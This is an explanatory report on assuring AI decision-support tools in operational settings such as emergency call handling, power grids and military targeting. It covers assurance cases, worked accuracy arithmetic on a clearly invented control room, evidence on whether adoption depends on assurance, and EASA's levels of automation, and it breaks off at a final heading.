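# Assurance of AI decision support in operational settings: why adoption depends on it, what evidence is needed, and how advice differs from automatic decision

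## What AI decision support is and what assurance means

AI decision support is software that uses a trained model to inform or recommend a decision while a service is running. Developers train the model with a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a set of past cases well. The software might set out options for an engineer in a power control room, or raise an alert during an emergency call. Its role can range from advisory, where a person makes the decision, to autonomous, where the software's decision takes effect without prior approval. Whatever the role, someone has to decide whether the system may go live, and may have to defend that decision later. Assurance means gathering evidence about the system and arguing from it, so that this person can judge how much confidence the system deserves for a stated use.

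### Operational settings

In an operational setting, the same kind of decision recurs, usually with little time for each, mistakes do harm, and a named organisation, the operator, answers for them. The front-line user is the controller, clinician or call handler who receives the algorithm's output while doing the job. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, compared railways, air traffic and electricity and found the decisions much alike. A disruption or emergency triggers them, the objectives conflict, and staff must choose from a very large set of possible actions, often in real time. A decision that staff take thousands of times a year also leaves a record to test against.

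Engineers dealing with an overloaded line in a power network have mostly relied on simulations and their own experience. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool to reach the control room of a company that runs a transmission network. It gives evidence for and against a range of options rather than the more usual single recommendation to accept or reject. The hope is that engineers will then neither rely on it too much nor ignore it.

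Some air traffic tools aim to reduce a controller's workload on the day itself. Others propose, up to a week ahead, how to distribute flights and controllers so that no one has too much to monitor, and staff have ample time to review those proposals. People remain responsible for safety in both cases, but they are a much better safeguard when they have days rather than seconds to check a recommendation.

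Emergency calls require some of the fastest decisions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of a tool that analyses calls for signs of cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping and someone at the scene needs to start chest compressions at once. Every second, the tool recalculates the probability of an arrest from the call so far. If the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, which the dispatcher may ignore. In the trial, the tool did not significantly improve dispatchers' own recognition of arrests. Research on such tools is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies from January 2021 to August 2026, of which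 two were randomised trials. Eleven of the 18 developed a model, but none of those tested it on independent data, such as calls from another region.

### Assurance, and the things people confuse it with

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 primer from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and structuring it in a logical argument. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines assurance by its result, as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. On either definition, assurance applies to a specific claim about an algorithm rather than to the algorithm in general, and for an operator that claim is about a particular use.

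Dstl also stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. Through assurance, a decision-maker learns how much confidence the evidence justifies, and the answer may be "not enough". With too little assurance, an operator may put an unsafe system into service too early or keep a good one out for too long. Honest assurance includes searching for negative evidence by deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. Dstl's rule of thumb is that a team that has found none probably has not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence should increase with the likelihood and consequences of failure, the number of systems in use, and the length of time they are used. Dstl called how much evidence is enough for a given risk "an unanswered question", and no formula has settled it since.

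Testing supplies part of the evidence. Dstl uses "test" to mean a pass-or-fail check of a single function, and "evaluation" to mean an overall judgement based on several tests and some experimental use. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against what the user needs, which the specification may not fully capture.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets set requirements. It can count as evidence, but only for what the requirements cover, and the requirements for AI are immature. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), technical standards for AI systems and for assuring them are still developing, and certifying assurance processes now could imply a consensus that does not exist. Regulation sets obligations, and assurance is a way of showing whether an operator has met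 them. An operator needs assurance even where no regulator asks for it, because a bad system can still cause harm.

Trust causes the most confusion because it describes the people using a system rather than the system itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) separates trust (whether people do trust a system) from trustworthiness (whether the system deserves it), and uses "justified trust" for trust that rests on reliable evidence. Call handlers may trust a tool that misses cardiac arrests, or stop trusting a good one after a bad week. A survey would measure their trust in both cases, but it would not be assurance because it would not show whether the tool deserves that trust.

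### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Here is a miniature for an invented ambulance control room that is considering a tool to listen for cardiac arrest:

- Claim: in this control room, the tool flags a larger share of cardiac arrests than call handlers recognise unaided.
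- Argument: it did so on recordings of the room's own past calls, which its developers had never seen, and future calls will resemble those.
- Evidence: a report comparing the tool's alerts, the handlers' decisions and the ambulance crews' findings, call by call.
- Context and assumptions: the claim covers calls on the room's present telephone system, and the case assumes that crews record arrests correctly.

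Real assurance cases have many layers. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety and standards, give the example of an electrical product. The claim that the product is safe rests on the premise that the electrical hazard is under control. That premise is itself a claim, which rests on the power cable being undamaged, which rests on adequate insulation. The chain ends where someone can produce a document or a test result. The argument also depends on assumptions, for instance that the user has some experience or that currents stay below a certain level.

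People tend to skip the argument. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in which the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that its training included deliberately difficult inputs, and the evidence is documentation of that training. Setting out all three makes a gap easy to see, because a record of training on difficult inputs does not show that the system copes with difficult conditions. Dstl would call this record process-based evidence, which covers how developers built the system, and would also expect product-based evidence, which covers how the finished system performs.

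A second check is whether the argument is valid and sound. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if true premises would make its conclusion true, and sound only if the premises are also true. The miniature could be valid but unsound if crews record arrests carelessly. Its claim is also weak, because a tool that flagged every call would satisfy it. Under the standard, a claim should set limits on a defined property and on the uncertainty about it, and state the conditions and period for which it holds. The miniature gives no figures and does not mention false alerts.

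### Why a trained model is harder to assure

With conventional software, engineers break down what the system should do into precise requirements for each part. They can then test each requirement and trace the result back to the system's purpose. Dstl point out that this is harder to trace with a trained model, because much of the requirement exists only in the training data. The data amount to an instruction such as "treat calls like these as cardiac arrests", but nobody has written down what "like these" means. If the examples include few elderly callers or second-language speakers, the requirement has a gap that no review of the program code will find.

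Testers therefore have no complete specification to check against. For a payroll program, they can calculate the right answer to any input and run a million checks overnight. For an emergency call, somebody has to establish whether the patient's heart had stopped, call by call, from records made after the event. When a test fails, it can be hard to know what to change, since there is no faulty line to correct. A good score on one set of calls is also only limited evidence of how the model will perform on the next. Developers who tune a model heavily to particular test data can make it perform worse on real calls.

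A trained model can also fail without any sign. It produces an output for any input it can accept, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and the output looks the same as usual. Deciding whether a new input is close enough to the training data is a hard problem. When an alerting tool fails, the screen can stay empty, just as it does in normal service. Blomberg and colleagues report that, because of downtime, the tool in the Copenhagen trial processed only 169,049 of 226,130 calls. The trial's design kept dispatchers from knowing whether the tool was running during a call unless an alert appeared, so an empty screen could mean that it had found nothing, had missed a cardiac arrest or was not running.

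These are differences of degree. Plenty of conventional software is poorly specified, and some of it has faults that go unnoticed for years. Dstl say it is generally difficult to tell software that works from software that only appears to work, and that AI makes this harder.

### Measuring accuracy: the invented control room

The same invented control room can supply numbers. They come from no real service. Its handlers take 200,000 calls a year, of which 2,000 are cardiac arrests. Working alone, the handlers recognise 1,600 of the arrests, or 80%. The tool's results over the same year of calls would be:

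| Invented example | Alert | No alert | All calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cardiac arrest | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Any other call | 5,940 | 192,060 | 198,000 |
| Total | 7,640 | 192,360 | 200,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 1,700 of 2,000, or 85%. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other calls that it flags by mistake, here 5,940 of 198,000, or 3%. Medical papers usually give the complement, 97%, and call it specificity. Lowering the alert threshold catches more arrests but raises more false alarms. The right setting depends on how bad a missed arrest is compared with a needless emergency response.

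A handler looking at an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. That is the share of alerts that are correct (positive predictive value, in medical papers): 1,700 of 7,640, or about 22%. The room would see about 21 alerts a day, and four or five of them would be real. A low share like this is compatible with a good tool. It follows from how rare arrests are, as the general formula makes plain, where *s* is sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of calls that are arrests:

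share of alerts correct = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at 1%, even a small *f* applies to 99 times as many calls as *s* does. Accuracy, the percentage of all calls that the tool classifies correctly, is also close to useless when *p* is this low, because a tool that never raised an alert would score 99%, higher than the invented tool's 96.9%.

The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with published results. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian model with a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. Strokes made up 684 of the 2,980 test calls, or 23%, and at that proportion about 54% of alerts would be correct. But the Bergen centre takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and Bergen had 1,303 stroke patients over two years, so the true proportion must be nearer 1%. At 1%,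 with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 4% of alerts would be correct.

The invented figures are in a realistic range. In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4% (a false-alarm rate of 2.6%), and 17.8% of alerts were correct. The real tool's false-alarm rate was slightly lower than the invented one's, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of the calls.

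The table does not show how many missed arrests the invented tool would prevent each year, even though the tool flags 1,700 arrests and the handlers recognise 1,600. The handlers miss 400 arrests and the tool misses 300, so the number depends on how many arrests both miss. If the handlers also miss all 300 that the tool misses, the tool flags only 100 of the handlers' 400 misses. If no arrest is missed by both, the tool flags all 400. In either case, a flagged arrest counts as a gain only if the handler acts on the alert.

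## Does adoption depend on assurance?

Supporters of assurance often argue that organisations will not adopt AI without it. If so, the time an operator spends gathering evidence also helps bring the system into use; otherwise, the main reason to spend that time is to reduce harmful mistakes. The evidence for the claim is largely interviews and the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. The evidence against it is that most US hospitals and the US military have adopted AI on a large scale with patchy testing. The evidence on each side conflicts less than it seems to, because "adoption" can mean buying a system, using it or relying on it.

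### Buying, using and relying

In the invented ambulance control room, managers adopt the tool in one sense when they buy it and approve it for live calls. Handlers adopt it in another sense when it is running and they look at its alerts. They rely on it when the outcome of a call depends on the alert being right, for example because a handler waits for an alert before asking whether the patient is breathing. None of these guarantees the others. Managers could buy the tool and never switch it on, or handlers could see 21 alerts a day and act on none. Handlers can also come to rely on the tool without anyone approving that reliance, if they gradually stop listening for signs that it usually detects.

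Most published adoption figures count purchases or users, which questionnaires or login records can capture. Measuring reliance requires comparing what people decide with and without the tool. The Copenhagen dispatch service had adopted its cardiac-arrest tool if adoption is measured by counting users, but Blomberg and colleagues found no significant gain in recognition of cardiac arrests.

### Where a lack of evidence can stop a system

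The fullest account of how missing evidence might hold AI back comes from UK defence and security. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) reviewed published guidance and interviewed 15 officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. They worked from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, with support from Imperial College London. They identified the sector's shortage of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure for assurance as one of the most critical barriers to widespread adoption.

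A system can stall at approval because a manager who will answer for its mistakes may refuse to sign. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that assurance helps senior decision-makers understand a system's limits before deployment and addresses their concerns about liability and reputation. Defence leaders are used to taking risks, but one interviewee said that although the forces have a process for risk on the battlefield, "I don't know how we apply that to models." Financial firms have a similar problem, because UK rules make named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. According to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*, Parliament's Treasury Committee wants the regulator to explain how much assurance it expects from those managers where AI causes harm. A manager who does not know how much evidence is enough might refuse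 every system, or might approve a system on very little evidence. Karner and colleagues did not count how often either happens.

A regulator or other authority can stop a system outright if the rules require its approval first. US military networks require an "authority to operate", which certifies that software is secure enough to run on them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the wait for a single authorisation at 12 to 18 months. Adoption here depends on assurance by definition, because approval requires evidence. But that evidence concerns the security of the network, and a system could pass while giving bad recommendations. An insurer that refused cover could have a similar effect. Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper for the trade body techUK, includes insurance in the "accountability infrastructure"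 she would like to see around AI. Documented refusals are hard to find, so for now the insurer's veto is best treated as a possibility.

Front-line users can also stop a system, by ignoring it or switching it off. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, users learn not to trust it and bypass it in the field. They give no measurements, and one of their own examples shows that users can instead trust such a system too much. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their crews had learned to trust the outputs unconditionally, even though nobody had worked out how the system could fail.

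Users may never see a test report. In the invented control room, where nearly four out of five alerts are false, handlers could give up on a useful tool unless someone shows them evidence that it finds arrests they would have missed.

Pilots that never become services are harder to explain, because many other things can go wrong. One interviewee cited an MIT report in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed, but the stated cause was poor integration with existing work. UK defence will not receive much of its funding for autonomy until 2027. Its procurement is also slow, and another interviewee warned that buying models the way the forces buy tanks would deliver one a decade. Karner and colleagues found that outside firms have little incentive to offer assurance for a project that may not survive its pilot. A pilot may therefore seem to have failed because evidence was missing,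 when nobody gathered the evidence because the pilot was already failing.

### The British case for assurance

Karner and colleagues have good evidence that people in defence and security want assurance. Interviewees feared errors that could lead to deaths or miscarriages of justice, and they wanted a way to distinguish what a system can do from marketing claims. Budgets are tight, and they needed to show that spending on AI produces a return. Policy also creates demand. Interviewees said that JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, had given them a common starting point for discussing assurance. Some operators obtain independent evidence for sensitive systems. For example, the police had the National Physical Laboratory arrange tests of accuracy and bias for the rollout of live facial recognition.

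However, an organisation can want assurance and still adopt AI without it, and several of the study's findings fit poorly with the claim that adoption depends on assurance. Assurance is most developed in the national security agencies. They adopted AI early, when there was hardly any outside market for assurance, and built their own because they had the skills. One of them, GCHQ, developed and then published Bailo, a tool that keeps a record of each model and puts it through technical and policy reviews. In these agencies, adoption seems to have led to assurance at least as much as assurance led to adoption.

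Elsewhere in the sector, some buyers see assurance as a box-ticking exercise. Others assume that anything the government has procured must already have it, so they will not wait for proof that a system is safe. One interviewee described a view of assurance in defence as "standing still and thinking about the problem" while others run towards delivery. Earlier research for the UK government also found that many potential buyers did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that apply to it or the value of assurance.

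The study does not compare organisations that had assurance with similar ones that did not. The closest it comes is a suggestion that the forces review war games played with and without AI assurance. Karner and colleagues propose this to communicate the value of assurance, but it would also be a reasonable test of whether commanders use a system more, or better, when they have evidence about it.

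Buckley argues more broadly that in energy, water, transport and other essential services, assurance produces the evidence that gives boards, regulators, buyers and the public confidence in AI. She adds that most operators of these services buy AI rather than build it, so the purchase is a natural time to ask for evidence, and that evidence several buyers can reuse saves each of them from repeating the work. But she also says that AI already supports energy, water and transport systems, and one of her priorities for government is to map where it is used and who is responsible for it. Operators have evidently adopted a good deal of AI without such a map.

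In its assurance roadmap, published in September 2025, the UK government also expected assurance to build confidence and so encourage firms to invest. It counted 524 companies in the assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and forecast that this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were removed. The forecast is that more AI will increase demand for assurance, so it does not support the idea that assurance increases demand for AI.

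Nearly everyone who argues that adoption depends on assurance has an interest in the claim. techUK represents technology companies and, according to its *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, leads the industry group in the government's assurance consortium. The government, which wrote the roadmap, wanted to increase AI use and build an assurance export industry. Some of Karner and colleagues' interviewees sell assurance or do it for a living. These interests don't make them wrong. People who work on assurance are well placed to see systems stall for lack of it, but they are less likely to see systems that went live without consulting them.

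### Hospitals and banks

US hospitals are the best place to check the claim against numbers. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey that asked hospitals about predictive AI built into their electronic health records, such as models that estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it, up from 66% the year before. Among the users, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% had evaluated some for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models:

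| Share of hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 (Chang and colleagues) | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Evaluated for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after release | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The "don't know" answers may be the most revealing. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. At about one hospital in seven, that person did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy, while only about 3% said that nobody had.

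Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and 51% responded, so the true rates of checking could well be lower. The survey question also did not measure how thorough the evaluations were. University of Minnesota researchers analysed data from 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 round of the same survey. They found, Healthcare Dive reported, that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them on their own data for accuracy, and 44% for bias. Hospitals did not generally wait for such checks before using the models, though checking has since become more common. Chang and colleagues found that the share evaluating all or most models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

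Size, money and choice of supplier seem to have mattered more. Of the hospitals that belonged to a larger group, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The figure was 90% for hospitals with the market-leading records system and 50% for those with any other. Four in five hospitals using predictive AI had a model from the company that supplied their records software, so adopting AI could mean turning on a feature of something they already owned. Better-resourced hospitals were also more likely to evaluate their models. Assurance and adoption would therefore rise together in a simple comparison even if neither affected the other.

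One finding does fit the claim that adoption depends on assurance. Comparatively few hospitals used predictive AI to recommend treatments, and Chang and colleagues suggest the high risk of errors may be why. Use grew fastest in billing (from 36% to 61% of users in a year) and scheduling, where mistakes do less damage. Hospitals may be demanding more evidence for riskier uses, or they may be starting with the easier ones.

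Banks and insurers have also adopted AI without always understanding it. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, roughly double the share two years earlier. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it. These figures don't measure how many firms accept a supplier's assurance without checking it, but a firm that only partly understands a bought-in model is not in a strong position to check. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that it will run the next survey in 2026.

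### The Pentagon's case for speed

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has gone further than hospitals or banks and argued openly that the drawbacks of assurance can outweigh its benefits. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside security authorisations, contracting rules and obstacles to sharing data. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth also wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion in buying them.

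He argues that military AI is a race and that a force relying on models that are months or years old will fall behind, so, he wrote, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said in a speech that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven targeting software, defended the board on similar grounds, arguing that the department's thousands of internal rules slow it down.

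Hegseth's proposal still called for evidence. He wanted troops to try systems in the field, report back within days and get improved versions quickly, with future funding to follow measures of usage and "mission impact". This makes some sense for software that changes every few months. Kane and Chaudhry, critics of the policy, accept that a version is often obsolete by the time its security review ends.

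Usage is a poor substitute for testing, though. People may use a bad system, particularly when headquarters ranks AI projects by speed and impact and reviews the budgets of exercises that leave AI out, as it does under the same memo. A system could then have many users as much because people feel obliged to use it as because it works well.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building its testing and assurance frameworks. She also noted that the memo does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards to replace those the board waives. If the board waived an accuracy test for a targeting tool, for example, the memo would not require anyone to add a second analyst's check or limit the targets for which staff could use the tool.

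In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) objects more broadly to governing military AI through contracts, calling the approach "profoundly inadequate". Hegseth's memo requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Under that clause, a supplier can no longer rule out uses it considers unsafe, and the department has to judge them instead.

The department has few people to do that job. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on findings by Congress's audit office.

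Official policy has since moved some way back towards testing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump kept the goal of removing unnecessary barriers but made assurance one of four pillars of policy. He ordered rigorous testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagree about how much to expect from the directive. Vinh Nguyen reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, while Michael Horowitz finds its principles sound but doubts that this administration will carry them out. Kane and Chaudhry add that the directive neither funds the assurance nor names an office to do it.

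Meanwhile, adoption went ahead. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had more than 1.2 million users, and that the department had trained over 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 users. Maven had more than 50,000 users. Stanley said that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. "The question now is not whether it works," he wrote, but he gave no accuracy figures or test results. The latest public figures that Kane and Chaudhry could cite were from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

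Maven may have improved a great deal since then, and the department may have unpublished results. But the department's leaders approved the system, its staff used it and its commanders relied on it in a war, with little public evidence that Maven's identifications were correct. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that adoption depends on assurance, unless "assurance" means whatever satisfied the people in charge.

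Removing barriers has not been enough either. The department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data, as well as weak evaluation and slow authorisation. They are not neutral, since Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. But Stanley was reporting on his own programme.

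### Working out the cost of delay

Hegseth is right that waiting can do harm. In the invented control room, the tool would flag between 100 and 400 of the arrests that handlers miss each year. If handlers acted on every alert, each month of delay would leave between 8 and 33 more arrests unrecognised. If the tool makes no difference in practice, delay does no harm. Judging the harm from waiting therefore requires evidence of how well the tool works.

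A rough calculation helps to decide whether a test is worth the wait. Let *q* be the chance that the tool works in this room, *b* the extra arrests recognised each month if it does, and *m* the months that the test takes. Let *h* be the extra arrests missed each month if the tool does not work, perhaps because its silence reassures handlers, and *t* the months before someone notices and withdraws it. If the test gives the right answer, it is worth the delay when:

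*q* × *b* × *m* < (1 − *q*) × *h* × *t*

Suppose, in the invented room, that *b* is 20, *h* is 10, the test takes three months and a failure would go unnoticed for a year. If the tool has an even chance of working, waiting loses 30 arrests on average and going live untested loses 60, so testing first is better. If good results elsewhere raise the chance to 70%, waiting loses 42 and going live loses 36, so going live is slightly better. If staff would spot a failure within a month, going live loses only 5 arrests at an even chance, compared with 30 for waiting.

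Much of the argument over the Pentagon's policy is about how long it takes to discover a tool's failures. Hegseth expects feedback from the field within days, which is realistic for a tool that drafts contracts because the person reading the draft can see the mistakes. Mistakes by a targeting system are harder to see. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the Iran campaign were correct, and a system whose accuracy is unknown could go on failing for a long time. A missed cardiac arrest is similarly hard to notice because nothing appears on the screen.

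The formula gives equal weight to a death from a bad tool and a death from a delayed one, which the law and the public may not. It also takes *m* as fixed, although some tests can run while the operator is waiting for something else. If a security authorisation takes a year anyway, a three-month accuracy test during that year adds no delay.

### Where assurance decides the matter

Adoption depends on assurance when someone outside the project can refuse the system and will do so unless given evidence. This applies to approvals required by law, authorisations to connect to a network and, less reliably, sign-off by a personally accountable manager. The requirement mostly applies to buying and approving, and its strength depends on the rule behind it. An operator's leaders can waive an internal rule, as the Pentagon's board may, but not a statute. Anyone planning a system should therefore find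 out early who can refuse it, on what authority, and whether their approval covers the quality of the recommendations or only the security of the software.

In many organisations, nobody will refuse to adopt AI, because it arrives as a feature of software the operator already has or because senior leaders have ordered staff to use it. Adoption then goes ahead whatever the evidence, and assurance affects how much harm the system does. Widespread use doesn't show that a system works well. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis-warning model that did badly when outside researchers checked it. Operators who adopt AI this way need assurance more than those facing a strict regulator, because nothing else will stop a bad system. Assurance is also less likely to happen on its own, so a named person should be responsible for it and have the time and money to do it.

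Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse, assurance mainly adds delay, and a short trial will usually teach an operator more than a long review. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives the example of contract drafting, which AI can cut from weeks to hours, but defends the guardrails against catastrophic risks. Even where mistakes would be serious, repeating reviews wastes time. US military bodies are supposed to accept one another's security authorisations, but Kane and Chaudhry found that this often still means repeating the whole review. They would speed up authorisation through provisional approval and continuous monitoring, and keep a separate, independent test of whether the system does what its supplier claims.

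An administrative label does not make a tool low-risk. A scheduling model that wrongly predicts that certain patients will miss appointments could keep pushing the same people to the back of the queue, and no single booking would look like an error. The risk depends on what the operator does with the output. In the invented control room, a false alert wastes a few seconds if the tool only prompts a handler to ask one more question, but it takes a crew away from someone else if the tool sends an ambulance by itself.

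## Deciding how much authority the algorithm will have

How good the ambulance tool must be depends on what the operator allows it to do, so the first task is to write down who decides what. A supplier's label is little help, because "decision support" can describe a tool whose user does nearly all the work or one whose user only presses "accept".

### Writing down who decides

In a March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a method for dividing tasks between people and the system, for companies seeking approval of systems that contain trained models. It asks companies to list everyone who will use the system, their responsibilities and expected training, and the tasks each person will do with it. Each task is then assigned to either the person or the system, never both at once, although it can later pass from one to the other. Companies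 are also asked to describe the operating domain, meaning the conditions under which the system should work, and to include scenarios in which it does not perform as expected. EASA wants user representatives to take part in planning and testing.

The record for the invented control room could be short. The tool estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest and shows an alert. The handler decides whether to treat the call as an arrest, sends the ambulance and coaches the caller through chest compressions. If the tool stops working, a supervisor tells everyone in the room. That last line is easy to forget, but without it nobody is responsible for noticing that the tool is off.

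To sort out which parts of a job a system takes over, EASA borrows from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, whose *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* appeared in 2000. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions:

- Information acquisition is sensing and recording, such as capturing the sound of a call.
- Information analysis is drawing inferences from the input, such as estimating the probability of an arrest.
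- Decision-making is selecting among alternatives, such as treating the call as an arrest or asking more questions.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice, such as sending the ambulance.

A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The invented tool automates listening and estimating but leaves deciding and acting to the handler.

The three researchers also described a ten-point scale of automation for decisions, and two neighbouring levels are easy to confuse in a control room. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the next, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If the handler is busy calming a caller and neither approves nor vetoes, an ambulance leaves only under the second arrangement.

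### EASA's levels

EASA combines the four functions with the authority the person keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | Authority the person keeps | Example from EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting incoming information or predicting from it |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or amends |
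| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction; the person can check every decision and stop every action | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares a picture of the situation with the person, who can still intervene in every action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can override it when an alert shows that safety requires it | Limited | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
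| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None given |

The person has "full" authority at all of the first three levels, so the word "full" alone does not distinguish a display from an automatic landing. At Level 2A, full authority also depends on the person being able to cross-check every decision the system makes. A pilot watching a landing may be able to do that, but a handler talking to a caller may not.

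EASA classifies a system as Level 1B if it helps someone select a course of action, even if there are only two options or the system shows only some of those available. A system moves from 2A to 2B when it takes over some authority and can renegotiate the division of work as events unfold. It reaches 3A when the person can no longer intervene in everything and steps in only for safety. EASA says applicants should classify whole tasks as the user sees them, because dividing a system into small functions can make it look more autonomous than it is. If a system qualifies for several levels, the highest applies, and applicants who are unsure should assume the higher level.

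The rule about doubt is useful because the boundary between 1B and 2A is unclear. EASA says that at 1B only the user carries out the chosen action, but in a note on the same boundary it allows some automatic action at Level 1. It also puts a system that automatically carries out the user's decision at 2A. A tool that sent an ambulance once the handler clicked "approve" could arguably fit either level, so under the rule it should count as 2A.

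The level also reflects everything the system can do, and stays the same throughout its use. This matters to an operator that buys a tool with automatic dispatch switched off, because someone may later switch it on.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds guidance on Level 3, which the 2024 paper had defined but left for later, and considers operations in which the person is remote or absent. A blogger's summary of its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), lists the six levels from the 2024 paper and a new Level 0 below them, for systems that analyse information in the background with no direct user and no link to a decision. At 3B, according to mefby, a separate system would take over monitoring. EASA (2026) also included Level 0 when it described its approach in September to a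 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities under ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

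An algorithm at a low level can still be high-risk. EASA assesses criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do, separately from the level, and uses both to decide how much to ask of an applicant. An algorithm that only recommends which power line to disconnect is at Level 1B, but a bad recommendation could cut off a hospital. One that dims the lights in an empty office could be at Level 3B and harm nobody. In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would not, for now, accept trained models in the most critical components, and it made no exception for models that only advise.

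### Does anyone check the output?

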